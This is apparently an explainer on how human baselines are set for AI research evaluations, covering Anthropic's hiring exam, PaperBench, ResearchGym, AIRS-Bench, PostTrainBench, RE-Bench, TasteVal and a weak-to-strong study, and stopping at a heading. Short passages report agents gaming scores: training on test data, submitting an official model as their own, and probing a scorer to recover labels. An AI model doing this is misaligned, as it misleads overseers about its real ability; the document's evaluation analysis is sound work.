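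The first version of the hiring test had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all candidates' four-hour results. These comparisons are unusually informative for a hiring test because they place the model within the range of actual candidates. But they depend on who took the test, as a Kaggle rank depends on who entered the competition.

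Hume responded with a second version of the exam that started where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. Hume also cut the time limit from four hours to two, mainly because the longer exam was hard to schedule. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the new version in under an hour, then stopped, concluding, as most people do, that it had reached the limit of the chip's memory. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and by the two-hour mark it had matched the best result a human had achieved in that time.

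In this comparison, Opus 4.5 had a hint from the exam's designer, and the candidate it matched had used Claude 4 heavily, since Anthropic allows AI tools in this exam. The "human" score was therefore the score of a person working with an older model, and it would tend to rise as the tools improved, even if the candidates' own ability stayed the same.

Hume then ran Opus 4.5 in a system that lets a model use far more compute on a problem, and confirmed that it could beat people within two hours. The table shows the published results for this version. The starting figure comes from Mintlify's documentation of the exam.

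| Attempt | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours with extra computing | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (roughly the best human result in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved system | 1,363 |

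The only human figure here, about 1,790 cycles, is the best candidate's result, and Hume gives no average. As with the speedrun's training times, a normalised score would hide most of the differences between the models. If the starting program scores 0 and the best two-hour candidate scores 1, every Claude result in the table falls between 0.98 and 1.03, although the last uses 37% fewer cycles than the first.

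Anthropic's launch claims for Opus 4.5 sounded stronger than Hume's later account, and someone who read only those claims could easily think that no person had done better on the exam. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*, the company said the model had scored higher than any candidate in two hours, using a method that runs several attempts and keeps the best. It also said that without a time limit the model had matched the best candidate ever. Hume writes that the fastest human solution ever submitted is still well ahead of anything Claude has achieved. Both accounts can be true if "best ever" meant the best within the two-hour limit, since some people kept working on the exam for much longer.

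After the second version was beaten, Hume looked for a replacement. The first attempt was based on a difficult problem from Hume's own work, about rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, probably because many engineers have struggled with similar problems and left plenty of material for a model to learn from. Hume then tried puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still outperform it, so the puzzles became the new exam. Anthropic released the original exam as a public challenge with no time limit, so later models may have trained on people's solutions.

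### What hiring tests leave out

A hiring test can pick out people who will do the job well even if it contains little of the job, because abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can speed up an unfamiliar program in four hours, for example, is usually good at related work too. Hume recalls an early candidate who scored far above everyone else on such an exam and, once hired, soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, though the exam had not tested for it.

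Opus 4.5 equalled the best candidate, but Hume says that Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do, including difficult debugging, designing systems and working out how to check that those systems are correct. Hume adds that such work is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Anthropic would have had good reason to expect a person with the same score to learn those parts of the job, but the score is no guarantee that an AI will.

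Employers also have no use for questions that every applicant gets right. Almost any engineer can remember on Thursday why the team abandoned an approach on Monday, so an interviewer has no reason to check. An AI might fail at this, and its interview score would not show it. Hume also deliberately left specialised knowledge, including deep learning, out of the exam because new staff could learn it at work. That was sensible for recruitment, but it makes a high score at best indirect evidence of AI research ability.

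Applicants are also a different group from employees. One of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher on the new puzzles than any candidate so far. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns its current employees, so a model could outscore every applicant and still fall short of some of the staff it would have to replace.

Hume chose the replacement exam's puzzles partly because Opus 4.5 failed them, which further limits the exam as a human baseline. This choice is reasonable for an employer who wants to see what candidates can add to the tools they already have. But it guarantees people a head start, so their lead on these puzzles is weak evidence of how they would compare with the model on engineering problems not chosen this way.

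## Published paper results as the human score

A published paper records a piece of research, including its method and numerical results, whereas interview questions test skills that researchers need. Evaluators turn a paper's numerical results into a human score in three ways. Suppose a paper describes a new way to shrink a language model and reports 82% accuracy on a test where the best earlier method gets 79%.

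An evaluator can give an AI the paper and ask it to reproduce the 82%. The evaluator can instead withhold the paper, provide the data and the 79% method, and see whether the AI can reach 82% with its own method. A third option is to ask the AI to beat the best published result on the test by any means.

The human score could be 82% in all three cases, but the AI's task differs among them. When the AI reproduces the paper, it follows a method that worked. In the other cases it has to find one, and may spend most of its time on ideas that fail, as the paper's authors may have done.

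### Reproducing papers: PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 20 papers that the organisers of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose for a talk or a spotlight. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and writes all the code from scratch. It can browse the web but may not use the authors' code. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh computer, which makes it easier to tell real results from published numbers that the agent has typed in.

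The OpenAI team behind the benchmark excluded papers that needed training across several machines, data from human participants or closed models such as GPT-4. It then asked 42 authors for help, and 20 agreed. The benchmark therefore covers well-regarded research that can run on one machine, which leaves out much of what large AI companies do.

PaperBench gives partial credit, because few attempts would get every number right. For each paper, the team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric that breaks the reproduction down into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total, and each rubric took weeks to write. Some items cover whether the code for a step looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Items are weighted by importance, so an attempt that meets requirements carrying 40% of the total weight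 scores 40%.

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI's language model o3-mini does the grading, for about $66 per attempt. Starace and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on five papers. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random marking got 0.49. The model was least reliable when judging whether code was correct (0.72) and most reliable when judging whether results matched (0.94).

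### What PhDs managed in 48 hours

The team also ran a recruited trial on some of the same papers. Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning, or were studying for one, attempted four papers, with three independent attempts at each. The organisers assigned each participant papers that the participant felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time, usually with the same type of chip as the AI, and could use assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued. The logged hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

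The best human attempts averaged 41.4% on the three papers where they lasted 48 hours. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. o1 led early on, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the PhDs overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favors the PhDs, because their figure is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average over three.

The PhDs scored 58.6 points below a complete reproduction. They were at most that far behind the authors' work, because Starace and colleagues don't expect the authors' own code to score 100% either. They found that this code is often incomplete or has bugs, and it also lacks the single script that PaperBench requires.

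The PhDs passed 72.4% of the weighted items on writing code, 20.4% of those on running it and 8.9% of those on matching results. They apparently understood the papers well enough to write most of the code, but reproduced few of the published numbers. This looks more like a lack of time than a lack of ability, since running experiments and fixing what goes wrong come late in a project, but that is a guess, because no one tested it by giving them another month.

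PaperBench therefore has two human scores for the same work. An AI that scored 60% on those three papers would have a normalised score of 0.60 against a perfect reproduction and 1.45 against the PhDs. If the papers defined "human level", the AI would fall well short of it, despite outscoring the best of three qualified people working for 48 hours.

Across all 20 papers, the best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. o1 reached 24.4% in a program that stopped it from finishing early, and 26.0% when it had 36 hours instead of 12. Those models date from 2024, so the PhDs' lead over them is not evidence that they would outperform AI at the end of 2026. The PhDs' 41.4% can still be used as the human score for comparison with a newer model if that model attempts the same three papers.

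PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev should be compared with the PhDs' 72.4% for writing code, not their overall score of 41.4%. Among o1's attempts, scores on Code-Dev correlated only weakly with scores on the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests agents on a subset of Code-Dev and stops them after an hour.

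### Matching a result without the method: ResearchGym

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* from five papers, chosen from 1,387 that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025. The five cover subjects such as teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones. For each paper, the agent gets the data, scoring code and earlier methods, but not the paper's new method, and tries to improve on the earlier ones. The human score is the paper's published result. The team restored the hidden methods to check that the published results could be reproduced, and blocked 160 web addresses where an agent might have found those methods.

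An agent using GPT-5 had one A100 chip, 12 hours and $10 worth of calls to the model for each attempt. It beat the best earlier method in one of 15 attempts. The task in that attempt was to explain a model's predictions from time series, and the agent also beat the published paper's result. Giving the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex had up to 24 hours and were similarly unreliable.

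The one success was mixed across the task's two main measures. On one, the agent scored 0.589, well above the paper's 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the 0.573 of the earlier method it was supposed to improve on. The agent still came out ahead overall because its gain on the first measure was bigger than its loss on the second. A researcher might still publish that result, but probably not as a plain improvement.

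ResearchGym's headline scores also need care, because they divide the agent's result by the authors' without subtracting the starting result. On the task about learning new categories, the authors reached 88.01% accuracy, the earlier method 86.75% and the agent's best attempt 80.42%. Dividing 80.42 by 88.01 gives 0.91, which sounds close to human level. The normalised score, with the earlier method as the starting point, is

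(80.42 − 86.75) / (88.01 − 86.75) = −5.0

The agent made things worse by five times as much as the authors had improved them. Both numbers are correct, but only the second shows that the agent would have done better by submitting the code it was given unchanged.

When Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the main idea of each hidden method, it still did not beat the earlier methods. In one case the agent's plan described the idea faithfully, but the code meant to generate new training data never produced any. GPT-4o had a similar problem with top entrants' ideas on MLRC-Bench. At least for these models, failing to think of the authors' method was not the main reason they fell short of the authors' result.

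### Beating the best published result: AIRS-Bench

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 tasks from 17 papers, including predicting molecular properties, answering questions and writing code. The human score is the best published result the team could find for each dataset. Agents get the data but no starting code or information about that result, and have 24 hours with one H200, a more powerful chip than the A100.

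The team tested 14 combinations of a model and the software around it, each at least ten times per task. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one attempt beat the record. The table gives the best agent's result on each.

| Task | Published record | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 90.5%, from a single standard model, RoBERTa, trained on the task's data | 93.1%, from RoBERTa and a newer model combined |
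| Rate how similar two sentences are (correlation with human ratings) | 0.85, from RoBERTa with a new training objective | 0.89, from a weighted average of three models |
| Work out what an ambiguous word refers to (accuracy) | 0.85, from a 2020 paper using the model T5 | 0.88, from a newer model with ordinary training |
| Forecast ride-share data (error, lower is better) | 1.185, from a general forecasting model not trained on this dataset | 1.153, from a small network trained on it |

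None of these records looks like the best that experts could have done. The sentence record comes from a 2023 paper, *Curing the SICK and other NLI maladies*, whose title suggests that its authors cared more about flaws in the SICK dataset than about a high score. The forecasting record shows how well a general model does on data it has not trained on. This is sensible to study, but the record is an easy target for an agent that can train on the data. In the third task, the agent started from a better model than the 2020 authors had.

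The agents still did competent work. On the first task, the winning agent combined models in a way that avoided overfitting, which takes some skill. But "beat the human record" suggests that people were competing for the record, and very few may have been on some of these datasets.

Later agents have beaten published records by wider margins. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a system that beat the code-generation record of 0.187 in all three attempts, averaging 0.231 with a best score of 0.281. On the ambiguous-word task, it averaged 0.909, against the record of 0.854. It also got a perfect score on a related task, but the paper warns that perfect scores are usually due to unfair solutions.

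A perfect score also becomes infinite on the benchmark's scale, so one suspicious attempt can make an average useless. Lupidi and colleagues set 0 at the worst result from any agent and 1 at the record, and measure progress by the logarithm of the remaining distance to perfection. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, since each step removes nine tenths of the errors.

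The team also rates every agent with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and enters the published records as one more player. The records are rated 1,674 and the best agent 1,146. With that gap, the higher-rated player should win about 95% of the time. But the records come from many specialists, as with SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs, so the rating doesn't describe any one person. A chemist who predicts molecular properties might do badly at forecasting ride-share data.

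### Official models as the human score: PostTrainBench

The human result can also be a finished model. A "base" model only continues text, so its developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents this second job, called post-training. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven tests to improve on, a single H100 chip and 10 hours. The agent's model is then compared with the post-trained version that the base model's developers released.

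The untrained base models average 7.5% across the tests, and the official models average 51.1%. The best agent in the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, so it closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap between them. In the ICML version, the best agent reached 27.9%.

Some of that improvement came only from better formatting. Base models often fail because they don't give an answer in the expected form. One of them scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions where guessing would get 25%. When the prompts contain a few worked examples, the same base models average 18.1% without further training. Measured from that score, the Opus agent closed only 15% of the gap.

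Expert teams built the official models using thousands of hours of chip time, hundreds of times what an agent gets for one attempt. But the agent has a narrower job. The official score comes from four general models that each took all seven tests, while the agent trained 28 models that each had to do well on only one. The official models' developers also had to consider safety, conversation and other languages, which don't count toward the score.

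This is why a few impressive wins mean less than they seem to. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on a test of calling software functions. Google's own version gets 67%, but Google had not built it for that test. SmolLM3 is a better comparison because the company Hugging Face had trained it to use tools. The agent's lead was smaller there, 91% to 84%, though Hugging Face had other aims as well.

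Agents can also inflate their scores by cheating. The function-calling test's data is online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. When the benchmark's automatic judge catches this, the attempt gets the base model's score, so the 89% should not come from cheating, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cases. In another case, an agent using Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead. If nobody had noticed, the benchmark would have compared the official model, which is the human baseline, with itself.

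Agents improved quickly on this benchmark, from 9.9% with a model released in September 2025 to 23.2% about six months later. Researchers have since run it with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *TrainExplorer* (2026). They have also built software to raise the scores, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) includes several examples. One of these systems, AutoTrainess, builds in human expertise in training models. This is a reasonable way to get better models, but it means that the AI score being compared with the human one partly reflects human knowledge.

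### What a published figure leaves out

For every task, AIRS-Bench stores the record's score, year, venue and paper title. It doesn't store how many people worked on the paper, how long they took, or how much compute they used. Most papers don't report the number of people or the time spent either, so an evaluator usually can't tell whether they are comparing 24 hours of an agent's time with two months of one student's work or two years of a team's.

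A single published score can reflect a lot of work, as one paper in ResearchGym shows. The paper improves how a language model splits up text about materials science. The paper's team had collected thousands of documents, made a new dataset from them and trained a model on it. The agent had 12 hours and always fell back on rules for matching patterns in text. Its results were worse than the earlier methods' results, but it also attempted a much smaller project.

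Published results also leave out failed projects. In ResearchGym, all five human projects beat the earlier methods, because a project that hadn't would not have become a highlighted paper. The agent beat the earlier methods once in 15 attempts. If researchers typically abandon four ideas for each one that works, their success rate is one in five, and the agent's record looks poor but not hopeless. Nobody knows the real rate for these five papers.

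On a public dataset, authors can also keep adjusting their settings for months to improve the test result they plan to report, so a published figure may be more like a score on Kaggle's public leaderboard than one on the private leaderboard. Agents in AIRS-Bench never see the test answers, but those in ResearchGym can run the scoring code as they work, which gives them some of the same advantage.

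All of this makes a published result harder to match than a typical researcher's work. Weak comparisons with older methods have the opposite effect. Researchers show that a new method is good by beating older ones, so they have little reason to spend weeks tuning the older ones. The paper may then set a record that a well-tuned old method would have beaten. An agent that does this tuning can pass the record without a new idea, much as the AIRS-Bench agents did by combining standard models.

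A published result can set the bar for human ability too high or too low, and evaluators can't tell which from the number alone, so it helps to check who else has tried to beat it. A record that many groups have tried to beat for years is probably close to what experts can do with the tools of the time, but a week of serious effort might be enough to beat a result from the only paper to use a dataset. Evaluators also have to consider whether the AI has already seen the paper, which is one reason ResearchGym used papers from 2025.

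### Papers as the standard for research ideas

Evaluators have used papers to judge ideas as well as results. They work out which earlier studies probably led to a published paper, give a language model summaries of those studies, and compare the idea it proposes with the one in the paper. The models' ideas tend to connect or combine existing approaches, while the published ones are more varied. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw similarly little variety in more than 20 attempts at the task about learning new categories, where the agents gave their methods different names but always used the same basic approach.

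A study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto used a different standard, recruiting more than 100 language researchers. Starace and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can produce ideas as novel as those of human PhDs within specific fields. The two findings are compatible, since each idea can be novel even if a hundred of them are much alike.

Published ideas also have an unfair advantage over a model's proposal. Authors write a paper after running the experiments, when they have dropped what failed and perhaps changed the question to suit what worked. The model's proposal has not been tested or revised in this way. It would be fairer to compare it with the authors' plan from before they ran anything, but papers rarely include that plan.

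## Recruiting experts to attempt the same tasks

In a recruited trial, evaluators can record the changed plans and failed attempts that published papers leave out. But they also have to choose the task, participants, equipment, instructions and time limit, and decide how to combine several people's results into one number. In a historical record, other people have already made these decisions.

### RE-Bench

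In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven tasks, or environments, that each take an engineer several hours. In four of them, participants speed up a training script, write a fast program for a graphics chip (GPU), repair a language model whose vocabulary has been scrambled, or use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger one. In the other three, they build a language model without operations such as division, train GPT-2 to answer questions, or write software that helps an older model solve programming problems.

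Each task comes with a weak starting solution, which has a normalised score of 0, and a strong reference solution by the task's author, which scores 1.

In all, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

These percentages help show whether the tasks suited the experts. If most experts had scored zero, an AI's zero would reveal little about its research ability, because the instructions might have been unclear or eight hours might have been too short. The experts reached a score of 1 in 24% of attempts, so that score is well above what an expert typically achieves in a day. An evaluator who calls the reference solution "human level" is setting the bar at roughly the best quarter of attempts.

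### Equal time through best-of-k

After eight hours on a problem, a person can usually make good use of eight more, whereas the AI agents of 2024 tended to get stuck and gained more from starting again. Wijk and colleagues therefore compared people and AI over the same total time, which either could split into several attempts, with only the best one counted. For a total of 32 hours, the human score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, and the AI score might be the best of sixteen two-hour attempts.

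If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts reaches it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Experts reached the reference solution in 24% of their attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, the best of four expert attempts would reach it 1 − 0.76⁴ = 67% of the time. An agent with only a 5% chance per attempt would reach it 56% of the time in sixteen attempts, so best-of-k scoring can make an unreliable agent look nearly as good as a group of experts. For some purposes the agent is nearly as good, because a company that wants a faster training script needs only one attempt to work.

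Choosing the best of several attempts works only if somebody can tell which one was best. The agent can see its score on most RE-Bench tasks, but not on the task about predicting settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) therefore uses the average score for that task and the best score for the others.

Luck also matters more when only the best attempt counts. To estimate how much, Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts per task, drew many random samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. If the draws allow repeats, as they usually do in this method, any given attempt appears in about half the samples (1 − (23/24)¹⁶ = 49%). One outstanding attempt can raise the estimate a lot, but the range of results across samples will show this.

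### The 2024 result and where AI stands now

In the original study, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time budget. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, notes that taking the best of several runs significantly improved the AI's standing, though not to the level of the top experts.

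Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench in February 2026, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind gives each model 32 hours per task, divided into sixteen attempts, and leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. On average, the model did better than the task authors' own solutions, with the same total time in which people had easily beaten AI models in 2024.

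The largest gain Google DeepMind describes was on the training script, which the model cut from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds. Google DeepMind calls the model's result double the human-normalised score, which matches the speed, since 47 is half of 94. The usual formula gives a score of (300 − 47) / (300 − 94) = 1.23, or 1.60 with logarithms of the times. Whichever score is right, this task alone doesn't explain the high average of 1.27. If that is a simple average of five tasks, the other four average between 1.09 (if this one scored 2) and 1.28 (if it scored 1.23).

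Google DeepMind still judged the model to be below its alert threshold for automated AI research, so that threshold must be higher than 1.27. The company also defines the danger level as an AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. That is much broader than the benchmark, since a model can beat the reference solutions to five short tasks without being able to automate a team's work.

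The 1.27 score also doesn't show whether the model would beat the best of four experts, because the score is relative to the reference solutions. Comparing the model with the experts requires their 32-hour score, which comes from work they did in 2024.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a newer trial that is narrower and more tightly controlled than RE-Bench. The trial measures "experimental taste", the paper's term for skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The evaluators set the problem, so the trial does not test whether a researcher can pick one worth solving.

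They wrote eight tasks and have not released them, to keep solutions out of future training data. The topics include choosing training data, training language models, modelling human preferences and making a model resist malicious prompts. They published one example task, which they did not use in the trial. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion drawn from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on them, and the score is the model's average loss across the nine languages.

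All nine languages count equally, but the pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German and 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on the same Zulu pages four to five times. The researcher has to work out whether that repetition is worth it, which pages are junk in languages they may not read, and how much of the budget to spend finding out.

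Each task took about 30 hours to design and build. Before any expert saw it, the team reviewed trial runs by AI agents, tried to cheat the scoring, and had a person solve it. The team also required the best possible score to be far above what experts reach, so that the test would still work for models better than people.

The 24 experts had done research directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading research in the area and writing a short review of it, knowing only the outline of the problem. This makes the human score a better estimate of what a specialist can do, because it depends less on how fast the expert can learn the background during the test.

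The experts and the models described each experiment in words instead of writing code, so that a fast programmer would not beat a better scientist by running more experiments. A coding agent, the same version of Claude Opus 4.8 for everyone, carried out each experiment on a single H100 chip and reported the results. Nobody told the coding agent whether a person or a model had sent the instructions. Two other AI systems checked the messages in both directions to stop the researcher from dictating code and the coding agent from offering research advice.

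Each expert had 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Only time when the chip was busy counted toward the 40 hours, so thinking while it was idle counted only toward the overall limit. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

People and models worked under the same rules, but people had more of their experiments rejected. The best expert on each task proposed 49 experiments on average, of which the checking system rejected 5.6, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and had 0.5 rejected. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals had descriptions that left out too much. Across all the experts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten, so people were apparently still learning how to write for the system during the test. Rejected experiments used no chip time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't see the rejections as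 clear evidence that the setup held the experts back.

They checked whether the arrangement held back a model, and found that Opus 4.8 got nearly the same result when it wrote its own code as when it worked through the coding agent. They report no such test with people, who may be more used to finding ideas while working in the code.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is how much chip time a model needs compared with the best expert on the task:

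compute multiplier = chip hours the best expert needed / chip hours the model needed

Both times are measured at the same score, the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. Suppose the best expert finishes with a normalised score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1 at hour 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 at hour 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average multipliers across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

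This measure is useful for forecasting AI progress because chip time limits how many experiments a company can run. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets the same results with half the chip time.

The multiplier can also make small differences look large, because the weaker side always counts as having used all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving long before. Suppose the expert and the model both stop improving at hour 25 with almost the same score. If the model's score is slightly higher, its multiplier is 40/25 = 1.6. If it is slightly lower, the multiplier is 25/40 = 0.63. These jumps should roughly cancel out over many runs by two equally good researchers, but they magnify a small, steady lead.

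The formula does not count any improvement beyond the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units using models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. The published multipliers of the strongest models are thus partly estimates based on indirect comparisons.

The table gives some of the results. The last column is the final score divided by the best expert's score, regardless of the chip time used.

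| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best experts, but its final results were only 14% better. This can happen if researchers make most of their progress early and then improve slowly, because a slightly better model will reach the expert's final score much sooner. GPT-5's results show the same pattern, with half the expert's improvement corresponding to a multiplier of only 0.12. The last column shows how good the AI's solutions are.

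Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which each refused one), and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between tasks. They also leave out some of the uncertainty, because the calculation varies the selection of tasks and of the models' runs but treats the experts' results as fixed. A different group of 24 experts would have set different scores to beat, which could be enough to move Opus 5.5's lower limit of 1.15 below 1.

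However, the comparison favours people in at least one way, because each model's figure is the average of six runs and the human figure is the best of two or more attempts. The finding that Opus 5.5 outperformed this particular group is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. In the runs the team reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

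Neither the experts nor the models produced much that was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort the final solutions by originality. Of the experts' solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% substantially changed a component. No solution from either group had an important part that was missing from the literature. So TasteVal compares how well people and AI adapt known methods, and the result may not carry over to research that depends on a new idea.

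The tasks also had a clear score that researchers could check as they worked. On four of them, the team tested two models without showing them the score or explaining how it was calculated, and the models' multipliers fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had done the original version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without the score. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the lower figures as a minimum for how the models would compare with people who also had no score to check.

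### Two researchers for seven days

A much smaller human baseline comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Anthropic and participants in its fellowship programme. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

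In the main test, the models predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The strong model is trained on the weak teacher's labels, which contain mistakes, and the researcher tries to get it to outperform the teacher. The score is the fraction of the gap it closes between the teacher's result (0) and the result of the same strong model trained on correct labels (1), so a score of 1 here does not represent a human result.

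Two of the study's authors set the human score by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 0.97.

The comparison in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is weaker than TasteVal's because the people and the agents did different jobs. The two authors tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent their own and had the authors' code to build on. The agents also shared their findings, and people gave each one a different general direction to start from. The paper reports that agents without those directions made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the authors had.

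The authors also spent less total time than the agents. Wen and colleagues give the authors' time in days, which at eight hours a day would be 112 person-hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. An equal-cost comparison is more favorable to the agents, because the whole AI effort cost about $18,000, which would buy roughly 150 hours of human work at the $119 an hour that TasteVal uses for its experts.

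The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which helped them a lot. One trick was to train with many random seeds, keep the model that scored best by luck, and use it to train the next. Another was to change a single prediction and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says that the hacks it detected did not count toward the results, but unlimited scoring still makes it harder to know how much of the 0.97 would carry over to new data.

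Later tests suggest that some of the agents' gains would carry over to other settings. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about twice the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original test. The method that recovered 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tried at that scale.

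With only one human result, we can't tell whether 0.23 is typical. Other researchers might have reached 0.5 in the same week, especially if they had been free to try new ideas. A stronger human team could have narrowed the agents' lead but could hardly have reversed it, because the agents' 0.97 is already close to the result with correct labels. The study is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score, but much weaker evidence that they are four times better than human researchers.

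### What published human baselines leave out

The weak-to-strong study at least reports who did the human work and for how long. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines for large AI models and found that many evaluators had been less careful. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims that AI outperforms people. Common weaknesses included small samples, little explanation of how participants were selected, and no estimate of uncertainty in the human score.

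Their checklist covers a trial from design to publication. Evaluators should decide which population the baseliners represent, try out the test before using it, and justify the number of participants. They should recruit people in a way that fits that population and report their relevant experience. During the trial, they should give people and AI the same questions and comparable instructions, tools and incentives, or explain any differences. In the analysis, they should use the same measures for both and include the uncertainty in each. Finally, they should publish enough detail, and where possible the data, for others to check the comparison.

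*RE-Bench* and *TasteVal* satisfy much of this, but even *TasteVal* leaves the variation between experts out of its intervals. Two people's results on a task are very weak evidence of how a third would do. A power analysis can estimate in advance how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size, but few AI evaluations have the budget to recruit that many.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of papers in which people rated long AI-written texts, found similar problems. Of these papers, 77% give the number of raters, but 65% omit the platform used to recruit them. Only 9% report statistical measures, and none use power analysis to choose the sample size. These figures don't describe human baselines directly, because rating a text is different from attempting a research task, but they suggest that the problems Wei and colleagues found are widespread in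 AI research.

Some of the reporting takes almost no effort and requires no extra participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state the participants' qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A reader can interpret a "human score" much better after learning that it came from two of a paper's authors. A developer who has no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison, such as the scores of earlier models.

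### The cost of a trial

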